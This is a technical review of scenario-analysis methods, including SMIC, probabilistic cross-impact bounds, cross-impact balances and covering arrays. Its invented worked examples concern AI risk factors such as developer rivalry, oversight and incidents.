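The SMIC method, which Duperrin and Godet developed in France in 1974, is designed to correct inconsistencies in each expert's probability estimates. Experts estimate each event's probability, its probability if each other event happens, and its probability if each other event doesn't. A program then searches for scenario probabilities that imply estimates as close as possible to the experts' own, usually by minimising the sum of squared differences.

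In the contradictory example, one pair of answers implies a 0.18 probability that both the accident and the law happen, and the other pair implies 0.12. If the two overall probabilities stay fixed, the best compromise is 0.15, which changes P(A|B) from 0.9 to 0.75 and P(B|A) from 0.4 to 0.5. This adjustment is reasonable if the expert was being imprecise, but it makes no sense if he was answering questions about causes, because the program would then be averaging answers to two different questions. Turoff's respondents would at least have had a chance to notice the problem.

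SMIC was practical enough for people to use it on aircraft construction, world geopolitics and the nuclear industry, partly because the experts could answer by post.

### Pairs of events don't determine triples

Even a consistent matrix leaves most of the scenario probabilities undetermined. Ten events have 1,024 scenarios whose probabilities add up to one, so a full description needs 1,023 numbers. The experts supply ten overall probabilities and 90 conditional ones, but given the overall probabilities, the two conditional probabilities for each pair determine each other, so only 45 of the 90 are independent. That makes 55 independent numbers in total, and the other 968 have to come from another source.

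The smallest case has three events, each with a probability of 0.5, where every pair is independent. Any two of them happen together with a probability of 0.25. Let x be the probability that all three happen. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Scenario | Probability | Lowest x | All independent | Highest x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three happen | x | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Exactly two happen (each of 3 scenarios) | 0.25 − x | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
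| Exactly one happens (each of 3 scenarios) | x | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| None happens | 0.25 − x | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

Every value of x from 0 to 0.25 is consistent with the experts' estimates for individual events and pairs, so the three events could happen together anywhere from never to a quarter of the time.

The gap is proportionally larger for rare events. If each of the three has a probability of 0.1 and every pair is independent, x can be anything from 0 to 0.01, while full independence would give 0.001. With probabilities of 0.01, the upper limit is a hundred times the value for full independence. So if a catastrophe requires a dangerous model, a security failure and a capable attacker together, an analyst who has asked only about pairs can't tell whether the catastrophe is impossible or many times more likely than the product of the three probabilities.

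A simulation obscures this ambiguity because it always returns a single figure. If every pair is independent, the odds never change, and all three events happen in about 12.5 per cent of runs. That figure comes from the updating rule. Enzer's version assumes that one event multiplies another's odds by the same factor whatever else has happened, an assumption about triples that no expert was asked to assess. Turoff acknowledged that his own version left out higher-order effects, "hoping that the three- or four-way interactions are small."

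Roponen and Salo point out that random sampling also handles rare scenarios badly. A scenario with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs.

The obvious remedy is to ask about every triple of events, but ten events form 120 triples and forty form 9,880. Gordon accepted that triples may matter in practice but thought that collecting so many judgements would be far too complex. Even pairs are a burden, since a matrix of forty events has 1,560 cells, and he warned that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high".

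### What the criticism left standing

By the end of the 1970s the critics had replaced the original formula and found serious problems with the meaning of the inputs. Johnson also argued that a shift in the resulting probabilities could be statistically significant without mattering for policy. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) reports that critics also objected in principle to basing complex calculations on expert judgements. Weimer-Jehle's own method, cross-impact balances, does not use probabilities.

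The method also depends on an assumption that Gordon himself called unproved, that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than overall ones. If they don't, a cross-impact matrix replaces ten difficult judgements with a hundred. The exercise does make people explain how one event would lead to another and re-examine their assumptions when a result surprises them. This is useful even if the final probabilities are wrong, but they need to be right to serve as a risk estimate.

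### Bounding a risk instead of choosing one distribution

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, returned to probabilities because they wanted the method to meet the standards of safety regulation. A regulator usually wants a conservative estimate, one that may be too high but isn't too low. Methods that select a few consistent scenarios can't guarantee this, since they leave the other scenarios out of the total.

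Their approach therefore keeps the whole scenario space. They also changed the question put to experts, who estimate how many times more likely one state becomes if another is known to hold:

C = P(A|B)/P(A) = P(A and B)/(P(A) × P(B)).

The ratio is the same in both directions, so experts need to answer only once for each pair of states, and the contradiction over P(B|A) can't arise. For the law and the accident, the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 0.6/0.2 = 3. It measures whether states tend to occur together, not whether one causes the other, although an expert who thinks in causes may still give the wrong answer.

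The experts can give ranges, such as "between two and four times as likely". Each range rules out some sets of scenario probabilities. For each scenario s, the analyst also needs u(s), the probability that it leads to unacceptable harm. A computer then finds the largest and smallest total risk, Σ u(s)p(s), that the remaining sets of probabilities p(s) allow. If the largest value is tolerable, the system passes, and if the smallest is intolerable, it fails. Otherwise the analyst has to collect more information.

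In the example of three pairwise independent events with a probability of 0.1 each, if harm occurs only when all three happen, the calculation gives a risk between 0 and 0.01. That is enough information for a regulator who tolerates a risk of 0.02, but one who tolerates only 0.005 needs more. A single further judgement may be enough. If an expert says that the third event has a probability of at most 0.2 once the other two have happened, the upper limit falls to 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Analysts can use the bounds to decide when to ask about a triple, so they don't have to ask about all 120.

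Salo and colleagues also suggest checking for contradictions during the interviews. Before asking for a new judgement, the program calculates which answers are still compatible with the earlier ones. The expert can then reconsider on the spot, so nobody has to guess afterwards which answer was wrong. This method gives the early answers more weight, because they limit the later ones.

Their demonstration concerns a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, with nine factors such as earthquakes, water flow and the condition of the barriers. Seven of the factors have two states and two have three, which gives 1,152 scenarios. The risk is the probability that the radiation dose to people exceeds a safety limit. Salo and colleagues calculated the upper bound three times, adding information at each step:

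| Information used | Upper bound on the risk |
| --- | --- |
| Ranges for the probability of each state | 0.576 |
| Plus cross-impact ratios for factors with a direct link | 0.571 |
| Plus near-independence of the six factors that nothing else in the model influences | 0.427 |

They stress that the figures are illustrative and are not evidence about the safety of the actual site. The ratios in the second step described real influences, such as a major earthquake making fast degradation of the barriers between 1.6 and 7 times as likely. These ratios hardly changed the bound, because the calculation still allowed for the worst states of the six background factors tending to occur together. Ruling that out lowered the bound by a quarter.

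So most of the improvement came from statements that factors don't affect each other, with every ratio held between 0.995 and 1.005. Such statements may be defensible for earthquakes and the chemistry of concrete, but they would often be hard to defend for AI, where competition between developers could affect oversight, security and the pace of deployment. An analyst who couldn't claim independence would get a bound closer to the one in the first row, which might be too wide to support a decision.

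The demonstration is also easier than most real cases. Its probabilities and ratios came from an existing Bayesian network of the site, not from new expert interviews, and computer models helped estimate the chance of harm for each scenario. Salo and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it difficult to estimate harm for every scenario, and suggest judging it from the two or three most important factors. In *Asiantuntija-arvioiden määrittäminen todennäköisyyspohjaiseen ristivaikutusarviointiin*, a bachelor's thesis from the same university on eliciting judgements for the method, Lyly (2020) expects larger studies to take much more time and effort. Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques that AI companies could borrow from other industries and gave cross-impact analysis the lowest of their three grades, "encouraged".

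Keeping every scenario ensures that no combination is missed, but the method is only slightly better than a morphological box at finding missing factors. Asking for probabilities helps reveal a missing state, because an expert whose probabilities for the listed states add up to 0.9 has to explain the remaining 0.1. Once someone has proposed a new factor, a test from Salo and colleagues can help decide whether to add it. The factor probably isn't worth adding if the chance of harm is the same in all its states, or if a factor already on the list completely determines it.

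Some users need one probability per scenario rather than a range, for example to build a Bayesian network. Roponen and Salo provide a version that finds a single distribution even when the judgements conflict, and they used it to study what 3D printing could mean for the Finnish Defence Forces. Unlike a simulation, it always gives the same result for the same judgements. But the judgements about pairs still allow many distributions, so the probability it gives for three events together depends partly on how the method selects one. Before relying on that probability, an analyst could also calculate the bounds to see how much it might vary.

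## Cross-impact balances

Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balances in Stuttgart in 2001 to avoid practical difficulties with the earlier cross-impact methods. Instead of estimating probabilities, experts judge whether one state promotes or hinders another and how strongly, usually in whole numbers from −3 to +3. They judge each direction separately, so they can say without contradiction that accidents promote a strict law and that the law hinders accidents. *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 100 studies have used the method, on subjects including innovation, public health and climate change.

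### Adding up the influences

The experts fill in a matrix with a number for the effect of each state on every state of the other factors. Weimer-Jehle recommends that a state's effects on the states of any one factor add up to zero, because supporting one state of that factor works against the others.

The analyst then takes a scenario and adds up the influences on each factor. The total for state l of factor j is its impact score,

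θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l),

where zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the judgement of how that state affects state l of factor j. The scores of all the states of one factor make up its impact balance. A scenario is consistent if no factor has a better-supported state than the one it is in:

θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every factor j and every state l.

Ties are allowed. "Consistent" therefore means more here than in a pairwise consistency check, where it means only that the states can coexist.

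In Weimer-Jehle's published example, five acquaintances each agree with a statement, disagree with it or are indifferent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 scenarios. In one of them, Tom is indifferent, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement adds +3 to "Tom agrees" and −3 to "Tom disagrees". Max's disagreement adds −2 and +2. Tom's balance is +1 for agreeing, 0 for indifference and −1 for disagreeing. The scenario is inconsistent because agreeing has the highest balance but Tom is indifferent. Nancy's state is inconsistent too. Only 2 of the 243 scenarios are consistent for all five people. In one, everybody is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while the other three disagree.

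An analyst can find the consistent scenarios by checking all 243 or by repairing inconsistent ones, a procedure Weimer-Jehle calls succession. Moving Tom and Nancy to their best-supported state makes both agree with the statement, and their new influence leads Max to agree too. That turns Ray against the statement, which changes Helen's position, and hers changes Tom's. After these five steps nobody has a reason to change, and the group has reached the second consistent scenario.

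Because the number of scenarios is finite, succession eventually returns to a scenario it has already visited. It ends either in a consistent scenario, which is its own successor, or in a repeating cycle of inconsistent scenarios. Every matrix has at least one such end point, but a matrix may have only cycles and therefore no consistent scenarios. Weimer-Jehle defines an end point's weight as the number of starting scenarios that lead to it.

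The procedure above changes all the misplaced factors at once. Weimer-Jehle describes three alternatives: moving each misplaced factor only to a neighbouring state, changing only the most inconsistent factor, and ranking the factors by speed and changing the fastest misplaced one. All four rules lead to the same consistent scenarios, but they can produce different cycles and weights.

### A worked example

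Suppose a group studies three factors: rivalry between AI developers (high or low), oversight (strict or lax) and incidents (frequent or rare). The judgements below are invented. The scores for "lax" and "rare" have the opposite sign from those for "strict" and "frequent", and neither oversight nor incidents affects rivalry.

| Source of the influence | Effect on strict oversight | Effect on frequent incidents |
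| --- | --- | --- |
| High rivalry | −2 | +1 |
| Low rivalry | +2 | 0 |
| Frequent incidents | +3 | – |
| Rare incidents | −1 | – |
| Strict oversight | – | −2 |
| Lax oversight | – | +2 |

One scenario combines low rivalry, strict oversight and rare incidents. Strict oversight scores 2 − 1 = +1, so lax oversight scores −1. Frequent incidents score 0 − 2 = −2, so rare incidents score +2. Both states of rivalry score zero. No factor has an alternative state with a higher score, so the scenario is consistent.

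The next table repeats this for all eight combinations. A combination's inconsistency is the largest gap between the score of any factor's present state and the score of that factor's best alternative.

| Rivalry, oversight, incidents | Score of the oversight state | Score of the incident state | Inconsistency | Successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, strict, rare | +1 | +2 | 0 | itself |
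| Low, strict, frequent | +5 | −2 | 4 | low, strict, rare |
| Low, lax, rare | −1 | −2 | 4 | low, strict, frequent |
| Low, lax, frequent | −5 | +2 | 10 | low, strict, frequent |
| High, strict, frequent | +1 | −1 | 2 | high, strict, rare |
| High, strict, rare | −3 | +1 | 6 | high, lax, rare |
| High, lax, rare | +3 | −3 | 6 | high, lax, frequent |
| High, lax, frequent | −1 | +3 | 2 | high, strict, frequent |

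Only one combination is consistent, and the other three with low rivalry lead to it. The four with high rivalry form a cycle. Frequent incidents lead to strict oversight, which makes incidents rare. Once incidents are rare, rivalry erodes the oversight, and lax oversight makes incidents frequent again.

### The harm in passing states

An analyst who reported only the consistent scenarios would present a single, favourable future. The results would omit high rivalry, although nothing in the matrix makes it unlikely and half of the starting scenarios end in the cycle. They would also omit the combination of high rivalry, lax oversight and frequent incidents. The method excludes this combination because frequent incidents provoke stricter oversight, but the incidents would already have caused harm by then.

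The method was designed to find stable scenarios. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes it as a way of identifying "possible stable futures", which are useful for planning an energy system over 30 years. A risk estimate also needs the damaging scenarios that don't last, because a bad six months can account for much of the expected harm.

Two of Weimer-Jehle's proofs help to explain when a cross-impact matrix has consistent scenarios. If every influence between two states has the same strength and sign in both directions, the matrix always has at least one consistent scenario. It also has no cycles when one factor changes at a time, because each change raises the scenario's total score, so the system can't return to an earlier scenario. If the two directions instead have equal strength but opposite signs, at most one scenario can have every factor in a state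 that scores strictly higher than all its alternatives, and usually there are no consistent scenarios.

Incidents and oversight are close to this second case, because incidents promote oversight and oversight suppresses incidents. Many dangers lead to responses that reduce them, so matrices about risk may be more prone to cycles than most. *Large-scale scenarios as 'boundary conditions'* (Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha, 2019) describes cycles as comparatively rare and omits them from its extension of the method. Leaving them out may be reasonable for the trade and security scenarios in its example, but it would be a risky default for accidents.

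### Reporting cycles and allowing a margin

The simplest remedy is to report cycles alongside the consistent scenarios, since succession finds both. But a cycle can be an artefact of the rule for changing factors. Schweizer and colleagues studied a matrix with three factors (population, income per person and education), each with a high, medium and low state. When they changed all misplaced factors at once, 8 of the 27 scenarios led into a cycle between two scenarios that differed in both income and education. When they changed one factor at a time, in order of how quickly the factors change, the cycle disappeared.

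The weights also changed with the rule. The scenario with high population, low income and low education was consistent under both rules, but it attracted only itself under the first and six scenarios under the second. An analyst who chose scenarios to study by weight might have dropped or kept this one depending on a software setting. The cycle in the AI example doesn't depend on the rule, because only one factor is inconsistent at each step. Running the calculation under at least two rules is an easy way to check whether a cycle depends on the rule.

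An analyst can also accept scenarios that are slightly inconsistent. In the AI example, allowing an inconsistency of up to 2 adds only the two scenarios with high rivalry and frequent incidents. Allowing 4 gives five scenarios and allowing 6 gives seven, so the filter soon excludes few scenarios. The choice of margin is somewhat arbitrary, and the margin has to grow with the scores, because doubling every number in the matrix doubles every inconsistency. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) includes a threshold for when an inconsistency becomes significant and discusses accepting more scenarios as one way to fill important gaps in the results.

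Kemp-Benedict and colleagues use a margin for the opposite purpose, to find which consistent scenarios a small disturbance would dislodge. They start from a consistent scenario, move to others whose states score almost as well, up to a chosen threshold, and then let succession run to see where the system settles. They call this procedure simulated annealing, after a search technique modelled on the heating and slow cooling of metal. In their invented example about trade, security and economic performance, 4 of 36 scenarios were consistent. With a threshold of 3, these four formed two pairs, and the scenarios in each pair turned into each other.

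The surviving AI scenario fails this test even with a threshold of zero. Low and high rivalry score the same, so nothing keeps rivalry low, and a switch to high rivalry starts the cycle. A consistent scenario can therefore depend entirely on a factor whose state the matrix does not determine.

Schweizer and colleagues make succession random. In one version, a change is more likely the more support the new state has over the current one, so even a consistent scenario has some chance of breaking down. These versions show which inconsistent scenarios the system tends to stay in. The results depend heavily on the formula, though, and under one of the three they tried, no consistent scenario was stable. They recommend treating the output as a thought experiment and warn against quoting its probabilities.

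### Versions with several time periods

Other researchers have divided the future into periods, so that a scenario can appear in one period and be gone by the next. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) describes an earlier version by Vögele and colleagues, in which the analyst finds the consistent scenarios for the first period and checks whether any factor has crossed a threshold, such as a technology becoming widespread. If one has, the experts fill in a new matrix for the next period. The result is a tree of possible histories. The work is hard to plan because nobody knows in advance which matrices the study will need.

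Zhao's own version collects all the matrices from the experts at the start, then links each period's highest-weighted consistent scenario into a chain. This is quicker but poorly suited to risk analysis, because it discards cycles and keeps only one scenario per period. If the AI matrix applied in every period, the chain would show low rivalry, strict oversight and rare incidents throughout. Zhao also points out that if a very good and a very bad scenario have equal weights, the chain may jump between them from one period to the next.

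*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) describes a version of the method that keeps unsettled states. Its example, the move to a low-carbon economy, has 15 factors with three states each. The judgements come from *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), in which language models took the place of experts. Ross limits how many changes the system can make in each period and records the scenario it reaches, whether or not it is consistent. He also records how far the worst-placed factor falls short of consistency, and adds up these shortfalls over the whole path to measure accumulated strain.

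In the runs with random disturbances and one stronger shock in 2030, an average of 43 per cent of the periods ended in an inconsistent scenario. The standard filter would have removed all of these scenarios. The 43 per cent depends on the limit Ross set, so it isn't an estimate of how often real societies are out of balance. In another type of run, Ross also varied the judgements at random, and 14 of the 500 paths (2.8 per cent) ended in high emissions. In the other types of run, that share was at or near zero.

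Ross warns against reading these steps as real dynamics, because they project expert judgement through time and nobody has fitted them to data on how fast anything changes. Schweizer and colleagues note that succession may also reverse an irreversible change, such as a technological breakthrough, in the next step, which makes no sense. The same problem would arise with a developer that had published its model's weights. In the AI example's cycle, the system recovers completely from frequent incidents. If one of those incidents were a catastrophe, the later steps would be meaningless.

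### What the method adds to a pairwise check

A pairwise consistency check would have kept all eight scenarios in the AI example, because any two of the states can coexist. Cross-impact balances add the direction and strength of each influence. High rivalry and frequent incidents push oversight in opposite directions, and their scores of −2 and +3 determine the net effect. The method also captures indirect influence. In Weimer-Jehle's example, Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both consistent scenarios although neither influences the other directly. Ray influences Helen, who influences Tom.

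Cross-impact balances doubles the number of judgements, because the experts score each pair of states in both directions. A strong negative score is also weaker than an X in a morphological box, because other influences can outweigh it. If two states can't coexist, the group has to enter a negative score too large to be outweighed, or run a pairwise check as well.

Adding the scores assumes that a 3 equals a 2 plus a 1, but Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) note in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* that the judgements are ordinal, so experts can say only that a 3 is stronger than a 2. Weimer-Jehle proved that some changes to the scores don't affect which scenarios are consistent, such as multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number or adding the same amount to all of a state's effects on one factor. Uneven changes can affect it. If the effect of frequent incidents on strict oversight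 were +2 instead of +3, strict and lax oversight would tie under high rivalry with frequent incidents, and the scenario the filter had removed would be consistent.

The sums can represent some effects that depend on a combination of causes. Suppose the theft of a model requires both weak security and a capable attacker. If each condition adds 1 to "theft" when present and subtracts 2 when absent (with the opposite signs for "no theft"), the total is +2 when both are present and −1 when only one is. Weimer-Jehle used this construction and a similar one for "not" to prove that cross-impact balances can represent any system with a finite number of states. But representing a system this way may require extra factors invented for the purpose. The proof also doesn't help if an expert, judging one influence at a time as the method requires, scores weak security without thinking about attackers.

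The consistent scenarios reflect indirect influence, but the matrix doesn't show how large that influence is. Ross and colleagues borrow a calculation from economics that traces how a change in one industry's output spreads through its suppliers and their suppliers. Applied to a cross-impact matrix, it estimates the total effect of changing one factor, including feedback that eventually reverses the change. They calculate this effect around one consistent scenario at a time, so the method doesn't directly apply to a cycle.

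### Searching spaces too large to enumerate

Only checking every combination is guaranteed to find all the consistent scenarios in an arbitrary matrix, and Schweizer and colleagues say this is feasible up to about 10 billion combinations. Twenty factors with three states each give 3.5 billion combinations, but 25 give 847 billion. Ross stopped enumerating much earlier, at the 14.3 million combinations of his 15 factors. This is understandable when the matrix changes between runs and periods, since each new matrix would need its own search.

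When there are too many scenarios to check them all, the usual approach is to start succession from a random sample and collect the end points. Like the random runs of the earlier cross-impact methods, this can easily miss a consistent scenario that few starting scenarios lead to. Succession isn't a model of real history, so having few such starting scenarios is poor evidence that a scenario is unlikely and no evidence that it is harmless.

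Analysts can avoid sampling if the matrix divides into groups of factors with few links between them. Zhao describes methods that solve each group separately and then join the partial scenarios that agree on the shared factors. With three states per factor, two groups of 10 and 11 factors that share one factor have 236,196 combinations in total, compared with 3.5 billion for the full set of 20. Solving the groups separately misses no scenarios if all the influences on the shared factor come from one group. If both groups influence it, this approach can miss scenarios, because the state with the most support overall may not have the most support within each group.

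Kemp-Benedict and colleagues shrink the matrix by replacing a set of large-scale factors with a single factor whose states are the scenarios that survived their disturbance test. This replacement is justified when smaller-scale developments have too little influence to change the larger system. They think a Caribbean country such as Jamaica could treat global economic scenarios as fixed, but Denmark might not be able to, because it belongs to the European Union, which can influence the world economy.

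Kemp-Benedict and colleagues tested the shortcut on an invented country, its region and the world. The full matrix had 18 consistent scenarios after they merged equivalent ones. The reduced matrix had 15, including one that the full matrix did not have. The scenarios that the reduced matrix missed had less than 5 per cent of the total weight, and the team considers such scenarios negligible for many, perhaps most, purposes. For risk work, someone would need to read the missed scenarios before deciding that they are negligible.

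## Choosing a small set by coverage or diversity

When a pairwise check leaves tens of thousands of scenarios, analysts need a second way to cut the list. Keeping only the most likely scenarios would discard the improbable disasters that a risk estimate should include. Analysts can instead choose the set as a whole, requiring that the scenarios together contain every pair of states, that they differ from each other as much as possible, or that each one represents a group of similar scenarios.

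### Six scenarios for 144 pairs

Software testers have a similar problem, because a program with many settings has more combinations than they can run. One of their solutions is the covering array, a table with a column for each factor and a row for each test. In a covering array of strength t, every combination of states of any t factors appears in at least one row, so strength 2 covers every pair of states and strength 3 every triple.

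This example uses nine invented yes/no factors: a dangerous model exists (A), developers are racing (B), the model's weights are public (C), someone steals the weights (D), oversight is lax (E), the great powers are in a crisis (F), power grids depend on AI (G), companies hide incidents (H) and a capable attacker is active (I). These give 2⁹ = 512 scenarios. The factors form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of yes and no, which makes 144 pairs of states. Each scenario contains 36 of these, so a few scenarios can cover them all. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

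| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Scenario 1 contains every pair in which both answers are no. In the other five scenarios, each factor is "yes" exactly three times, and no two factors are "yes" in the same three scenarios. Any two groups of three scenarios out of five must overlap, so any two factors are both "yes" in at least one scenario. Because the groups differ, each also includes a scenario that the other lacks, which gives yes with no and no with yes. The six scenarios therefore cover all 144 pairs.

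Five rows can cover at most four yes/no factors, so six is the minimum here. The minimum grows very slowly as factors are added. Ministry of Testing's *Software testers, unite!* prints a six-row array for five factors. The array above has room for a tenth (with a 1 in rows 4, 5 and 6), although adding it doubles the space to 1,024 scenarios.

Six scenarios chosen at random would cover about 118 of the 144 pairs of states on average, because each pair has a probability of (3/4)⁶, or about 18 per cent, of appearing in none of them. But it takes 18 random scenarios to bring the expected number of missing pairs below one.

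The example so far leaves out the pairwise check. Suppose the group rules out C and D occurring together, because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. Only scenario 2 contains that pair, but deleting the scenario would also lose 11 permitted pairs that appear nowhere else, including a dangerous model during a great-power crisis. The analyst should instead replace scenario 2 with two copies, one with C changed to "no" and the other with D changed to "no". The seven scenarios then cover all 143 permitted pairs. In a larger box, software has to build the array from the scenarios that pass the check, since deleting barred scenarios afterwards leaves some permitted pairs uncovered.

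The guarantee also covers only pairs of states. Nine yes/no factors have 672 triples of states, and the six original scenarios contain 462 of them. No scenario combines a dangerous model, stolen weights and a capable attacker, although each pair of these appears in at least one. Thirteen scenarios are enough to cover every triple. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows a 13-row array that does this for ten yes/no factors, and removing one column gives an array for nine.

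*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives a rule of thumb for factors with more states. If each factor has v states, an array of strength t needs at least vᵗ rows, and in practice up to two or three times as many. For example, a device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10²⁰ combinations. One tool covered all its pairs in 180 tests, but covering every combination of four values would take about 20,000. By the same rule, the earlier space of 14.3 million scenarios (15 factors with three states each) would need between 9 and 27 scenarios to cover all pairs and between 27 and 81 to cover all triples.

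An analyst can also use coverage to assess a set of scenarios chosen by another method. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to calculate the share of combinations that any set of tests contains. If a brainstorming group in the nine-factor case wrote one scenario in which everything goes wrong and another in which everything goes right, the two would cover 72 of the 144 pairs and miss every pair in which one factor goes wrong and the other goes right.

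### The software failure records

Covering pairs is a good shortcut only if failures seldom need more than two conditions at once. To check this, Kuhn and colleagues counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure in records of real software failures. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is "high" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two, and testing all pairs would find the fault.

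Wallace and Kuhn, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Of the 342 recalls involving software, 109 had records detailed enough to count the conditions needed to trigger the fault. Testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97 per cent of these faults. The other three needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four.

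Failures of a widely used web server were harder to trigger. About 40 per cent needed one condition, another 30 per cent needed two, and almost 90 per cent needed three or fewer. No failure of the server, or of the web browser in the same study, needed more than six. Some bug reports did not make clear which conditions mattered, so the researchers may have counted too many conditions. Kuhn and colleagues then added 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and found a similar pattern. Most failures needed only one condition, and the number of failures fell with each additional condition required.

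Later NIST pages draw on more data. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies in which the most complex failure needed a combination of four to six conditions, although in one study the researchers had planted the errors. The page describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Our Research Program* cites thousands of failure reports, none of which involved more than six conditions.

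These results support testing combinations of four to six values much more strongly than testing pairs. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that studies have found pair testing could identify from 50 to 97 per cent of software faults. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six values, but does not guarantee that even this will find every defect.

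Kuhn and colleagues use the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket to show that a single condition can trigger a spectacular failure. The rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4, and its software could not convert the larger number. The case also shows the limit of any covering array, because a tester who had copied the velocity range from Ariane 4 would have covered every listed combination and still missed the fault.

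### From ordinary software to AI systems

An early test of the method on an AI system used NASA's Remote Agent, software that planned the operations of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. A team tested it with all pairs of input values. Kuhn and colleagues report that these tests detected over 80 per cent of the bugs that affected whether the planner found a plan and whether the plan was correct, but only about half of the bugs in its planning engine and interfaces. The team didn't investigate how many conditions it took to trigger the remaining bugs.

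Remote Agent was an expert system, which works from knowledge that people have written down. Inputs are harder to divide into states for systems that learn from data. Suppose engineers want to test a self-driving car in simulation and cross eight factors, such as weather, light and type of road, with four states each. That gives 65,536 combinations, and by the rule of thumb, 16 to 48 simulated drives would cover all the pairs. But testing one drive per pair assumes that a car that handles one foggy night will handle others. Testers make the same assumption about ordinary software when they divide a continuous input into ranges, and Kuhn and colleagues consider it reasonable in many cases if the ranges are well chosen. The assumption is harder to defend for a neural network, which may recognise a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in a slightly different one, so the engineers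 would need to run many variations of each drive.

Driving also unfolds over time, and Kuhn and colleagues expected combinatorial testing to be less effective for real-time software whose failures depend on the order of events. They thought it might still work for parts of such a system. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) also lists timing and the division of inputs into ranges among the method's remaining problems.

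### Social and organisational risks

The failure records give weaker support for covering pairs in a study of social risks. The medical device failures in Wallace and Kuhn's review had caused no death or injury, so the review excluded the outcomes that matter most in risk work. About two-thirds of the software recalls lacked the detail needed to count conditions, and those failures may have been more complicated than the rest.

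Counting the conditions a failure required is also much harder outside software. A tester can change one setting and rerun the program to see whether it still fails. Investigators can't rerun an organisational accident with a different manager or a larger budget, so they can't easily separate the conditions it required from those that happened to be present.

The limited evidence on complexity suggests that social failures may need more conditions than software failures do. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* finds that bugs with at least one indirect cause involve more interacting factors than simple bugs, which have only direct causes. Most causes of an organisational failure are indirect. Kuhn (2012) also suggests that complex faults may make up a growing share of those that remain as users find and fix the simple ones. If so, a well-regulated industry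 might have few simple accidents left. However, an earlier comparison by Kuhn and colleagues found simpler failures in medical devices already on the market than in software still in development.

The biggest difference is in how people recognise a failure. A tester runs each row and sees whether the program works, whereas someone has to read a scenario and notice the danger. Scenario 3 in the table above contains 36 pairs, and a group writing a story about it might concentrate on the race between developers and never consider that power grids depend on a model whose makers hide incidents. Coverage ensures that the group's scenarios include the pair, which a free-form session doesn't, but it can't ensure that anyone thinks about it.

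A study of AI risk should therefore use pair coverage to check its selection and cover triples where it can. In the nine-factor example, covering triples means reading 13 scenarios instead of six.

### Picking scenarios that lie far apart

Covering arrays often have more rows than a planning team wants to write up. Teams that can use only four or five scenarios often choose them for diversity. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* argues that scenario sets tend to be conservative, with every scenario close to business as usual, or unbalanced, with an arbitrary mix of conservative and extreme scenarios. It proposes Scenario Diversity Analysis, which generates sets that are as diverse as possible in a mathematical sense.

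Any such method needs a measure of distance. The simplest is the number of factors on which two scenarios differ. Suppose that five scenarios have survived a pairwise check and the team wants four of them:

| Scenario | Oversight | Competition | Cyber defences | Incidents | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | strict | slow | strong | rare | closed |
| 2 | lax | fast | weak | frequent | open |
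| 3 | strict | slow | weak | frequent | closed |
| 4 | lax | fast | strong | rare | open |
| 5 | strict | fast | strong | frequent | licensed |

Scenarios 1 and 2 differ on all five factors, so their distance is 5, and so is the distance between 3 and 4. Scenarios 1 and 3 differ only on defences and incidents, so their distance is 2. The six distances among scenarios 1 to 4 add up to 5 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 20. Any set of four that includes scenario 5 adds up to 19. The most diverse set by this measure is therefore 1 to 4, none of which includes licensed access.

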